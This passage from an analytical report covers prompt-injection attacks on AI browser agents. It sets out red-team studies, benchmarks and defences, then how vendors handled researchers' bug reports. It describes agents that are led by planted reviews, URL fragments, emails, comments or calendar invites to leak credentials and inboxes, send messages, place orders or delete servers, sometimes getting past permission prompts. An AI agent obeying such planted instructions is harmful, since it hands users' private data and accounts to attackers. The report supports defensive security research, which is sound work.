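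The control runs show that the review caused the purchase. Agents make mistakes without any attacker, and one that sometimes misreads order forms might buy two shirts from any page. If the review had no effect, an extra shirt in 12 of 30 runs with the review and in none of 30 control runs would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 tests. A smaller test would be much less convincing, because three successes in five runs against none in five would happen by chance about once in 12 tests.

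The control also shows whether the injection stopped Chrome from requesting confirmation. Chrome requested confirmation before almost every ordinary purchase, so the malicious review must have prevented the request. If Chrome had rarely requested it in the control runs either, the researcher would have found that the confirmation fails even without an attack, which is a different bug that may still be worth fixing.

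She lists the five incomplete attempts separately because vendors and researchers disagree about how much a partial attack proves. Adding them to the 12 would raise the rate from 40% to 57%, above OpenAI's threshold, even though nobody lost money in those five runs.

A report should state what the user has to do for the attack to work, because vendors give less credit to attacks that need unusual help from the victim, beyond ordinary use such as asking an agent to buy a shirt. Google's *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, distinguish bugs that need only a visit and a single click from those that need more, and exclude bugs that need an unreasonable number of interactions.

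If an attack succeeds in 12 of 30 attempts, its true success rate is probably between 23% and 59%. The researcher can therefore recommend that the triager try it at least 12 times, which gives about a 95% chance of at least one success even if the true rate is only 23%. If all 12 attempts fail, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, and the triager should check whether the model, a filter or the account setup has changed since the date in the report.

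The same numbers can help show whether a bug has been fixed. If a bug seems to have disappeared but its report is still open, Chromium suggests that the reporter search old versions of the browser for the change that fixed it. This can identify a fix in Chrome's own code but not one in a model or filter on a server. An outside researcher can only test for a server-side fix by repeating the attack. Twenty failed attempts in a row would suggest that the success rate had fallen from 40% to below 14%. Showing that it had fallen below 1% would take 299.

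## Controlled tests of AI browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026, using websites they built themselves so that they knew every word an agent could have read. They assumed that some injection would eventually work, so they put little effort into writing clever ones and focused on what each browser would then let its agent do.

### What the agents could read and do

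Each test page gave different facts about a fictional person called Alice. For example, the main page listed cats among the animals she liked, and a frame embedded from another site listed horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. The researchers listed other animals in a second tab, in hidden text and further down the page. On separate pages, they checked whether the agent could read what a user had typed, type into a form, and follow an instruction on the page.

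The researchers recorded a yes if the agent succeeded once. If it failed, they repeated the test at least three times in new chats. A yes is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do. A no is weaker evidence, because an agent that succeeds on one attempt in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

| Browser agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
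|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
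| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read another site's frame and type into a page. An attacker with a working injection could use both abilities to take data from one site and send it to another. Edge, Brave and Firefox did not let their agents read frames or type. But Edge's agent read tabs from other sites without asking permission, so its safety depended partly on its inability to act. A vendor can change that quickly. Chrome's agent gained the ability to type during the tests, when Google released its Auto Browse mode.

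The tests could not always show whether a browser's design or its model's training had stopped the agent. Firefox was the clearest case of design, because it sent the model only the main page's text, in a prompt the user could see. Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included a frame's content in early trials but not in later ones, which suggests a guardrail rather than a boundary in the browser's design.

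Two agents, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome, could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome, which has access to every site, could also run its own JavaScript in any page or frame.

The researchers built a working data-theft attack only for Atlas. The attacker's page embedded a frame from another site and contained a prompt injection. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's text and typed the summary into a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded frame stealing data from the page around it. The reverse attack is more realistic because many sites don't show private content when embedded in another site's page, while private pages routinely include adverts. For Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the conditions for such an attack but no working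 injection.

An agent's memory creates a risk even without an injection. Comet combined facts about Alice from several earlier pages into one answer. If a user once visited a fake bank site, an agent that combines memories this way might later give her that site's phone number as her bank's. Chromium would probably class that as misleading output.

Microsoft partly funded the study, and its browser was among the more restricted browsers. But the test pages are public, so other researchers can check the results.

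### Reporting a missing boundary

The researchers sent their findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. According to their paper, Google, Microsoft and Brave replied thoughtfully, while OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and the Firefox team had not replied.

Later accounts differ. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that did not reply, and it omits Perplexity. The University of Washington reports that Perplexity declined and Firefox did not respond. The project page therefore probably names Firefox by mistake instead of Perplexity among the vendors that declined. If so, Perplexity gave the same reason as OpenAI. It may have replied after the researchers finished the paper.

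OpenAI's objection has some merit. In the basic test of page instructions, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified. Chromium's fresh-session rule excludes this kind of help. The theft from Atlas also relied on an injection that the researchers call "simplified".

There is still a good case for accepting a report that relies on a cooperative prompt. Chromium already lets researchers simulate a race condition, and a cooperative prompt can similarly stand in for an injection that someone may find later. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), treats every website as a separate trust zone that the browser should strictly isolate. By that standard, an agent that mixes data from two sites has a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it.

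Users often want an agent to combine information from different sites. Someone who asks for a summary may expect it to cover an embedded frame, and a vendor could reasonably call that a feature. The best test for a bug is whether the vendor has promised to keep the sites apart. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, for example, are meant to keep unrelated frames away from the model. If Chrome's agent reads such a frame once that protection is in place, a researcher should be able to report it without demonstrating an injection. But the first version lacked part of the protection, so the result from early 2026 may show only that Google had not finished building it.

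If the vendor has made no such promise, the researcher will usually need a working attack. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which probably opened after OpenAI received the Washington report, also requires one.

### Working injections against Atlas and Comet

Wang and colleagues supplied the missing injections in June 2026 with SOPBench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent will carry private data from one site to another. In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something on a site that holds private information, such as an airline account, and then to do an ordinary task on a second site, such as replying to a Reddit comment. The attacker places text on the second site instructing the agent to include the private information in what it writes.

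The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination, giving 50 combinations. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, so no real user's data was at risk. The group counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks did not count.

The group ran each combination 100 times on three open-source agents but only three times on Atlas and Comet, which they had to operate by hand. Adding up their results for Atlas gives 99 leaks in 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals are fairly informative, but the results for single combinations are not, because an attack that failed all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%.

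Atlas leaked far more often on imitation Google Forms (29 of 30 runs) than on imitation GitHub pages (12 of 30). On a form, the attacker can control the whole page, and the user has already asked the agent to fill in fields, so a request for more information may look like part of the task.

Atlas's overall leak rate of 66% is above OpenAI's 50% threshold, but that does not make the finding eligible for a reward. Each run used a different page and different prompts, so 66% is the success rate across many attacks, and one attack might work every time while another never works. To file a report, a researcher would have to repeat a single attack on the current version of Atlas. The study did not test Chrome, Edge or Claude for Chrome.

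Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser, for accidental leaks, which happen without an attacker. When the agent summarized a page with a frame from another site embedded in it, it copied the frame's private data every time. When the two sites were on separate pages and neither contained an injection, the group saw no leaks.

### A check before the agent types

The group then built SOPGuard, an addition to BrowserOS that applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the data with a label recording the page's origin. If the agent produces something new from that data, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels of everything that went into it. For a piece of text *x* derived from stored items in the set *J*, the labels are:

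*O(x) = ⋃ O(j), for every j in J*

Before the agent types *x* into a page *w*, SOPGuard compares these labels with the page's origin, *o(w)*. If *O(x)* contains any other origin, SOPGuard pauses the agent and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer.

In the shopping example, the user's email address would carry the webmail site's label, so SOPGuard would stop the agent from typing it into the shop's page. Like the same-origin policy, SOPGuard would not prevent a leak within the shop's own site or the purchase of the second shirt. It checks text when the agent writes it into a page, so a leak through a URL that the agent visits would presumably need a separate defence.

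SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to zero, both with and without an attacker. But the group treats a transfer the user approves as her own decision, not a violation. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks, but doesn't show whether users would make the right choice. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore warnings and that frequent requests make them less careful.

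SOPGuard increased the time for a task by between 2.07% and 5.79%. With GPT-5.4, an average task on one standard benchmark took 135 seconds instead of 132. There was no statistically significant loss in the agent's ability to complete tasks, although five runs per test could miss a small one. SOPGuard also adds API charges, because the model has to identify where each new piece of text came from.

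That last step makes SOPGuard partly a guardrail. It compares two origins by a fixed rule, but relies on the model's judgement to decide which data went into a summary. The two stronger models did this well, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 for agreement with human labels when the data came from up to ten sites. An attacker can try to corrupt the labels with further injected text. In 100 test cases, attacks optimised to do this raised the violation rate only slightly and needed many more queries, but the group acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist. Text that the agent copies word for word already has a label, so a vendor using SOPGuard could more safely promise a warning for copied text than for summaries.

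### Attacks on real pages

SOPGuard also depends on the page's origin being a reliable guide to who wrote the text. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) recorded which scripts had created or changed each element on 1,270 real web pages, and found that it often is not. The browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site the user was visiting. An advertising script that writes directly into a page, without using a frame, acts under that page's origin.

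Iqbal argues that such text would get past Chrome's rule on unrelated frames. He is probably right, but Google might not count this as a breach, because the same-origin policy has always treated a script that a site chooses to load as part of that site. Chrome's limits on the agent are based on the same origins.

His study also independently measured how often injections succeed. He planted attacks in 1,091 of the real pages and gave those pages to a conventional planner, a model that reads the whole page before choosing its actions. The attacks succeeded 73.1% of the time. His own system, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time, so the text of a review cannot influence a decision about the checkout button. Against INTACT's planner, 12.8% of attacks succeeded, and those could only trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

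The pages were more realistic than SOPBench's, but the planner was a research system rather than a finished browser. The 73.1% figure does not show how many of these attacks would get past Chrome's classifier, critic model and confirmations.

### Attackers who learn from failure

A fixed set of attacks lets researchers compare products fairly, but a real attacker can rewrite an injection that fails. When Wang and colleagues used a model to refine their injections, the average success rate against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 on imitation Reddit pages rose from 20% to 54%.

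Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured a larger change. They started with injections that a deployed browser agent had mostly encountered on live websites, and tried them on seven models in 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded in between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. The group then let an attacking system study each failure and revise the injection, with up to 64 attempts per task:

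| Target model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

A security team that tested GPT-5.5 only with the original injections would have concluded that it was almost immune. But the first two columns of figures are not quite comparable, because the original injection had one attempt and the revised attacks had up to 64. Some of the increase may therefore come from extra tries rather than better wording. An injection that first works on the sixtieth attempt may not work again when a triager replays it.

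The last column is the most relevant to bug bounties because many of the other attacks only changed the agent's answer, which most vendors would reject as a vulnerability. Against Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks succeeded on 40.57% of goals that only required changing the answer, but on 7.90% of goals that required an action, such as altering a file or sending a message.

Most of the researchers have ties to Perplexity, which sells a browser agent, so the study is not independent. They tested models running in a sandbox, without all the protections of a commercial browser.

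Even a 0% attack success rate may be weak evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect injections optimised against GPT-5.1 succeeded 62.2% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and never against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had not tailored those attacks to Claude, so the result shows only that they did not transfer to it. Injections in reviews on the target website worked less well than other kinds, which suggests that an attacker has better options than the malicious shirt review.

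People can adapt their attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, not only browsers. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals at least once. The low success rate matters to a user who encounters one random attack, but the 13 goals achieved matter more to a vendor, because an attacker can keep reusing an attack that works.

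Measured attack success rates also go out of date quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own browser tests, in which the rate fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. A bug report based on the older model could describe an attack that worked on that model but no longer works.

Some organisers now pay people to attack agents adaptively. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for such attacks, has set up a three-week bounty for indirect injections against production agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and several AI developers are sponsoring it. A prize winner has shown that an injection can work against a real product, but to earn a Chrome reward she would still have to reproduce the injection in Chrome and show what it did to the user.

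## What happened to reports that researchers filed

Vendors rarely publish their decisions on prompt injection reports, so most accounts of those decisions come from the people who filed the reports. Three vendors' decisions on one attack can be compared fairly directly, because Cato Networks, a network security company, reported it to Perplexity, Microsoft and Google within four weeks in the summer of 2025.

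### One attack, reported to three vendors

Cato found that text in a link's fragment, the part after the "#", could influence the answers of AI assistants in several browsers. The victim had to open the link and then ask the assistant a question. According to *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), the harm varied by product. Comet's agent sent the user's account details to an attacker's server in the background. The assistants in Edge and Chrome produced only misleading links and text, including a wrong dose of medicine. Edge asked users to confirm before it opened a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches.

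Simonovich reported the attack to the Chrome VRP on 23 August 2025, and a Chromium engineer reproduced it two days later. Google accepted one part of the report as a low-severity bug, because some links in the assistant's answers skipped the usual search redirect. It did not treat the injection itself as a vulnerability and directed him to the Abuse VRP. He filed there on 1 October, and two days later Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Google had not resolved the issue when Cato published its findings on 25 November.

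Google's reasons are public only through Simonovich. He explains in Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* that Google does not count control of a model's output as a vulnerability, even if the output contains harmful instructions, and that it called the effect "social engineering". This reasoning closely matches the FAQ's entry on web addresses, which specifically mentions fragments. Chromium added that entry around the end of August 2025, within days of his report. No source connects the two events, and Google may already have been drafting the entry, but he probably filed before it was public.

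Google's decision is hardest to accept for the wrong dose, which could injure someone even though it is only an answer on a screen. No researcher could ethically demonstrate that injury. The rest of the decision is easier to defend for Chrome as it was in August 2025, when its assistant could not yet click or type, than for later versions. If text in a fragment made today's agent take a harmful action, the FAQ's entry on harmful actions would apply instead.

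Microsoft received the report on 20 August, confirmed the issue in September and reported a fix on 27 October, 68 days after receiving it. In a statement that Cato published, Microsoft says the issue is "fully resolved" and that it also addressed similar variants. The harm in Edge was no worse than in Chrome, and under Microsoft's severity table it would seem to be a content-related issue. Microsoft may have fixed it without classing it as a vulnerability. Simonovich does not mention a CVE or a payment from any of the three vendors.

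Perplexity had the most harmful version of the attack and took the longest to fix it. Simonovich first reported it on 30 July, got no response, and opened a case through Bugcrowd two weeks later. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. He sent more scenarios, and Bugcrowd reopened the case and marked it reproducible, but nothing more happened until 10 October, when Perplexity rated the report critical and acknowledged mishandling it. Perplexity released the final fix on 18 November, 111 days after the first report.

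The attack did not work on Atlas or on Claude for Chrome, which has no direct access to the fragment. A browser can therefore block this route without making its model more resistant to prompt injection. Google's refusal seems to rest more on its definition of a vulnerability than on any difficulty with the fix.

### Brave's reports on Comet

Brave found a more damaging flaw in Comet in July 2025, while comparing other companies' agents with the one it was developing. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how a comment on a Reddit page could make Comet's agent give an attacker the login code for the user's Perplexity account. The user had asked only for a summary of the page. The attack would meet any of the published tests for an indirect injection, since the agent took private data from the user's email and posted it publicly without asking.

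Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report and made a first fix within two days. Brave found that fix incomplete the next day, but a test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the vulnerability. Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* on Particle.news, a news aggregator and therefore a weak source. The two companies' accounts are compatible, because Perplexity could have blocked the attack that Brave demonstrated while leaving Comet open to variations on it. The companies may not have agreed on what needed fixing, whereas with a conventional bug, the vendor and the researcher can usually agree on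 which line of code was wrong and check whether it has changed.

Brave reported more problems that autumn. PPC Land dates a second Comet finding, involving instructions hidden in images, to 1 October 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* also lists the Fellou browser among the affected products. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, quotes Brave's conclusion that indirect injection is "not an isolated issue, but a systemic challenge". If Brave is right, a vendor that marks a report as fixed has usually fixed only one example of the problem.

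### LayerX's report to six vendors

LayerX, a browser security company, built a malicious page that got six AI browsers and extensions to copy login credentials from a site where the user was signed in and pass them to an attacker. It reported the finding to all six vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, and Anthropic tried but failed to fix it in its Chrome extension. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, the makers of three smaller AI browsers, did not respond.

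LayerX lists its report to Perplexity as "Closed / ignored", so it is unclear whether Perplexity gave a reason. Perplexity received the report ten days after admitting that it had mishandled Cato's report. According to PPC Land, Perplexity had also marked earlier LayerX reports on Comet as "not applicable" because it saw no security impact.

A vendor could raise two objections to LayerX's demonstration, though neither is very strong. The first is that the user had asked the agent to complete a task set by the page, which gave the page's instructions more authority than a request for a summary would have. The second is that the stolen credentials were only a test file. Still, no ordinary user would expect such a task to involve handing over a work login.

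LayerX may have made its case harder to accept by presenting the attack mainly as a way to break an agent's safety guardrails. Chromium uses "guardrails" for protections whose failure it does not treat as a vulnerability. A report that began with the theft of credentials from another site would have fitted vendors' published rules better.

Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, gives the same list of outcomes and attributes it to LayerX. He asked the vendors for comment but reported no replies. Even the claim that OpenAI fixed the problem therefore depends on LayerX's account, although a firm that sells defences has little reason to invent a vendor's successful fix.

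### Zenity's findings in five products

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented the largest set of findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Zenity found more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In general, an email, a calendar invitation or a social media post could redirect an agent while it carried out a routine request.

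Zenity showed that a malicious email could make Claude's Chrome extension leak the user's inbox, share her Google Drive files and help an attacker take over other accounts. It reported this to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified the findings as "informative" and had not patched them by August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. On HackerOne, where Anthropic runs its bounty, that label generally means that a report contains useful information but does not call for a fix.

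That classification seems to conflict with Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, which treat bypassing a permission prompt as a vulnerability. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) reports that Zenity's attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the classification, such as an approval the user gave earlier in the session, but its reasoning is not public. Its current bounty policy dates from May 2026, so the staff who assessed Zenity's reports may have applied an older one.

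OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report on Atlas, which it received in January 2026. Zenity had made the agent message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts and get an order placed on her Amazon account. OpenAI's protections stopped Atlas from completing the purchase itself, but the order went through by another route. SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched in August. In a reply relayed by Gulf News, OpenAI called prompt injection an area of active research and said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year. The findings could still be unpatched after that work, because better general defences may make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

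The Atlas case is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do now because of two later changes. Two months after Zenity's report, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, which covers reliable attacks of this kind. It also announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August, a few days after the talk, and move its browsing features to a Chrome extension and its desktop app.

Perplexity patched the worst Comet finding, in which a calendar invitation gave an attacker access to files on the user's computer. Zenity reported it on 22 October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reported that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity published the attack in March 2026. But Notebookcheck adds that Zenity got past the block on file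 access twice.

Google was the only one of the five vendors to patch everything Zenity reported to it, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. The findings in Chrome included an attack that made Gemini delete a user's cloud servers. The other vendors told Zenity that they could not reproduce some flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before.

Of these reasons, only a vendor's decision that a flaw is not worth fixing should count as a refusal on the merits. A vendor that has seen the flaw before may agree that it is a vulnerability but owe the reward to someone else. A vendor that cannot reproduce an attack may have been unlucky when it tried.

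Zenity (2026) and CTech also report that some vendors treated the behaviour as intended, but neither names them. If SC Media is right about Google, these vendors must be among the other four. It is unclear from the press accounts which findings Microsoft fixed, so we can only guess whether it was one of them.

Even Zenity's co-founder, Bargury, partly agrees with the vendors' description. In *PleaseFix* (2026), he calls the access that vendors give their agents "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He is criticizing the designs, but a triager could use the same words to close a report.

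### A code flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

Google handled CVE-2026-0628, a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel, as an ordinary security bug. A malicious browser extension with common permissions could run its own code inside the panel. From there, the attacker could read local files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone without the user's consent. The user only had to install the extension and open Gemini.

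Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains why the attack exploited a flaw and not intended behaviour. Chrome lets extensions alter websites, so an extension is allowed to change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. But Chrome gives the same website much greater powers when it loads in the panel, and extensions are not supposed to control parts of the browser. The extension had therefore crossed a boundary that existed long before Gemini did, and it had done so without misleading a model. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) says that an extension with few privileges inherited those of the panel.

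Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026, at least 70 days after the report. Chromium's target for high-severity bugs is 60 days. Microsoft took about as long to deal with the prompt injection that Cato reported, so code flaws do not always get fixed faster than prompt injections. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw Unit 42 reported 8.8 out of 10.

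Forever Security, the current firm of Gal Weizman, the researcher behind the Chrome finding, later used the same idea against four other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) lists what the firm says each vendor paid:

| Product | What the extension could do | CVE | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
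| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read files and browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None | $600 |

The findings in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from the firm's own account. If the figures are right, Perplexity does pay bounties, which its help text leaves unclear, and three of the five vendors paid for reports that got no CVE. A missing CVE would therefore not mean that a vendor rejected the report.

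The vendors paid even though all five attacks required the victim to install a malicious extension, which is a bigger step than asking an agent to summarise an inbox. Anthropic paid $600 for an extension that could control Claude but classed Zenity's email attack as informative, although it could also control Claude and needed no installation. The two reports may have differed in quality or in other ways that are not public. Still, the contrast fits the vendors' written rules, which protect the separation between an extension and the browser more firmly than the model's ability to ignore instructions in an email.

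Flaws in ordinary code can also be hard to fix. In May 2026, LayerX disclosed that Claude's extension trusted commands from any script running on Anthropic's site, even if another extension had put the script there. Anthropic released a patch that added permission prompts, and LayerX bypassed it within three hours, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*.

### Payments for indirect injections

The only public record found of Chrome paying for an indirect injection is SC Media's report that Google gave Zenity a $1,000 bounty. The payment is plausible, but a search found no confirmation from Google. SC Media does not specify which of Zenity's findings the bounty was for or which Google programme paid it. Its article also contains at least one mistake, giving Atlas's age as 20 months when OpenAI had launched it only in October 2025.

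If Google did pay $1,000 for a report of an attack that deletes a user's servers, the reward was small for something so serious. $1,000 is a twentieth of the maximum Google announced for breaches of Chrome's agent and a seventh of what it reportedly paid for CVE-2026-0628. But the bounty may have been for a lesser finding, or Google may have cut the agent reward in its April overhaul.

The evidence is better for Gemini outside Chrome. In April 2025, the security company Tenable reported a prompt injection that could leak personal details Gemini had saved about a user, such as name and location. According to Tenable (2025), Google classed it as an abuse risk within a day and awarded a bounty five days later. In a screenshot of the attack, Gemini answers a greeting with a "Click here" link. If the leak required a click on that link, Google paid for a one-click leak, and Chromium's FAQ doesn't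 settle whether such leaks qualify.

Tenable reported a second leak later that month, this time through Gemini's web browsing tool. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google again called it an abuse risk and awarded a bounty on 12 June. Five days later, Google told Tenable that the product team was still working on mitigations. A researcher with a similar finding in Chrome might have had to wait longer for a bounty, because Chrome's reward panel normally waits for the fix.

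Tenable does not give the amounts. Both payments also predate Google's AI VRP, which now takes such reports.

### The cases side by side

A dash in this table means the available accounts do not give the information. Most statuses are as the researchers reported them, and some may have changed since.

| Report | Harm shown | Date reported | Vendor's classification | Fix | CVE | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
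| Brave: Comet | Login code stolen | 25 July 2025 | Acknowledged | Incomplete in August 2025 | – | – |
| Cato: Comet | Account details sent to attacker | 30 July 2025 | "Not Applicable", then critical | 18 November 2025 | – | – |
| Cato: Edge | Misleading text and links | 20 August 2025 | Confirmed | 27 October 2025 | – | – |
| Cato: Chrome | Misleading text and links | 23 August 2025 | Intended behaviour | None by 25 November 2025 | – | – |
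| LayerX: Atlas | Credentials stolen | 30 October 2025 | – | Fixed | – | – |
| LayerX: Comet | Credentials stolen | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored | None | – | – |
| LayerX: Claude in Chrome | Credentials stolen | 26 January 2026 | – | Attempted, failed | – | – |
| LayerX: Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | Credentials stolen | 30 October 2025 | No response | – | – | – |
| Zenity: Comet | Local files and passwords stolen | 22 October 2025 | – | File access fixed, after two bypasses | – | – |
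| Zenity: Claude in Chrome | Inbox leaked, accounts taken over | December 2025 and January 2026 | "Informative" | None by August 2026 | – | – |
| Zenity: Atlas | Messages sent, order placed | January 2026 | Acknowledged | General defences only | – | – |
| Zenity: Edge | Database corrupted | – | – | Not all findings fixed | – | – |
| Zenity: Chrome | Cloud servers deleted | – | – | Fixed | – | $1,000, unconfirmed |
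| Tenable: Gemini, two reports | Saved personal details leaked | April 2025 | Abuse risk | Mitigated | – | Paid, amounts not given |
| Unit 42: Gemini panel in Chrome | Files, camera and microphone exposed | 23 October 2025 | High severity | Early January 2026 | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |

Demonstrated harm seems to help a report but does not guarantee acceptance. Bugcrowd reopened Cato's report on Comet after Simonovich supplied more scenarios, and Google rejected the version that changed only Chrome's answers. But Anthropic labeled a demonstrated account takeover "informative", and Perplexity closed or ignored a report of stolen credentials.

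Reports to the same vendor also had different outcomes. Perplexity began fixing Brave's finding within two days, took 111 days to handle Cato's and, according to LayerX, never acted on the credentials report. Those differences may reflect how well Perplexity ran its reporting channel in 2025 more than any rule about prompt injection.

The extension flaws in Chrome and Edge each received a CVE, but none of the accounts of indirect injections mentions one. This is partly because Chrome's CVEs come with new stable versions, and a change to a model or filter on a server may not require a new version.

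### What the public record leaves out

These cases cannot show how often vendors reject injection reports, because the number of reports they receive is unknown. Researchers have good reason to publish a serious finding that a vendor dismissed, but they will probably stay quiet about a weak report that was rightly closed. Accepted reports can also remain hidden. For example, a $1,000 payment would be too small for a report to be covered by the new disclosure policy of Google's main programme.

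In January 2026, Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft and other attacks on agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on when to publish. Readers therefore cannot tell which vendors refused.

Most of the firms in the table also have something to sell. Cato's article on its attack recommends Cato's own products as protection, and Unit 42's recommends Palo Alto Networks' browser. Brave competes with Comet. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the same week as its Black Hat talk. These interests give the firms a reason to choose the most alarming examples and to describe vendors' responses unfavourably. They do not make the demonstrations false, and several vendors confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

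The firms do not always describe their own results consistently. SC Media concluded from Zenity's research that Chrome was the only browser that looked good, while Gulf News reported that Zenity considered Atlas the best protected. Chrome may have had the better record on patches and Atlas the stronger defences at the time of testing, but neither publication explains the difference.

Simonovich, Brave and LayerX also don't give success rates. Simonovich records whether his attack worked in each browser, but not how many times he tried it. Without a success rate, an outsider cannot tell whether a vendor that failed to reproduce an attack was careless or unlucky, or whether a reported fix stopped the attack or only made it succeed less often.

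Vendors could settle some of these questions by publishing their reasons. For the injection cases, the vendors' own explanations are mainly Microsoft's statement to Cato, OpenAI's reply about Zenity's findings and Perplexity's brief response to Brave. Anthropic's verdict of "informative" and Google's of "intended behaviour" both come from accounts of what the companies told the researchers. A fuller explanation from either company might show that it applied its rules sensibly to facts the researchers left out, or that the researchers described the decision fairly.

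## Whether a manipulated model is a security vulnerability

Around January 2026, Microsoft made opposite decisions on two sets of reports about its Copilot assistant. The first came from cybersecurity engineer John Russell. According to the security blog HackingPassion, his four findings included a leaked system prompt, a way around Copilot's file upload limits, and commands that ran inside Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed his cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

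The second came from the security company Varonis, which called its attack Reprompt. As described in The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the victim clicks a genuine Copilot link with a prompt in its address. Copilot then takes further instructions from the attacker's server and sends back the victim's private data, even after she closes the chat. Microsoft fixed this one.

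Reprompt took data from a victim, but as described in the published accounts, none of Russell's findings took anything from another user. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes leaked system prompts and injections that affect only the attacker, so the refusal was at least consistent with its rules.

TecnetOne, a security company, presents the dispute as a choice between real threats and known limitations of language models. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs, which is a good answer to the claim that every model must fail in this way. But Claude's better result shows only that Microsoft could improve Copilot, and a vendor may be able to reduce a weakness that it never promised to exclude.

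### Three positions

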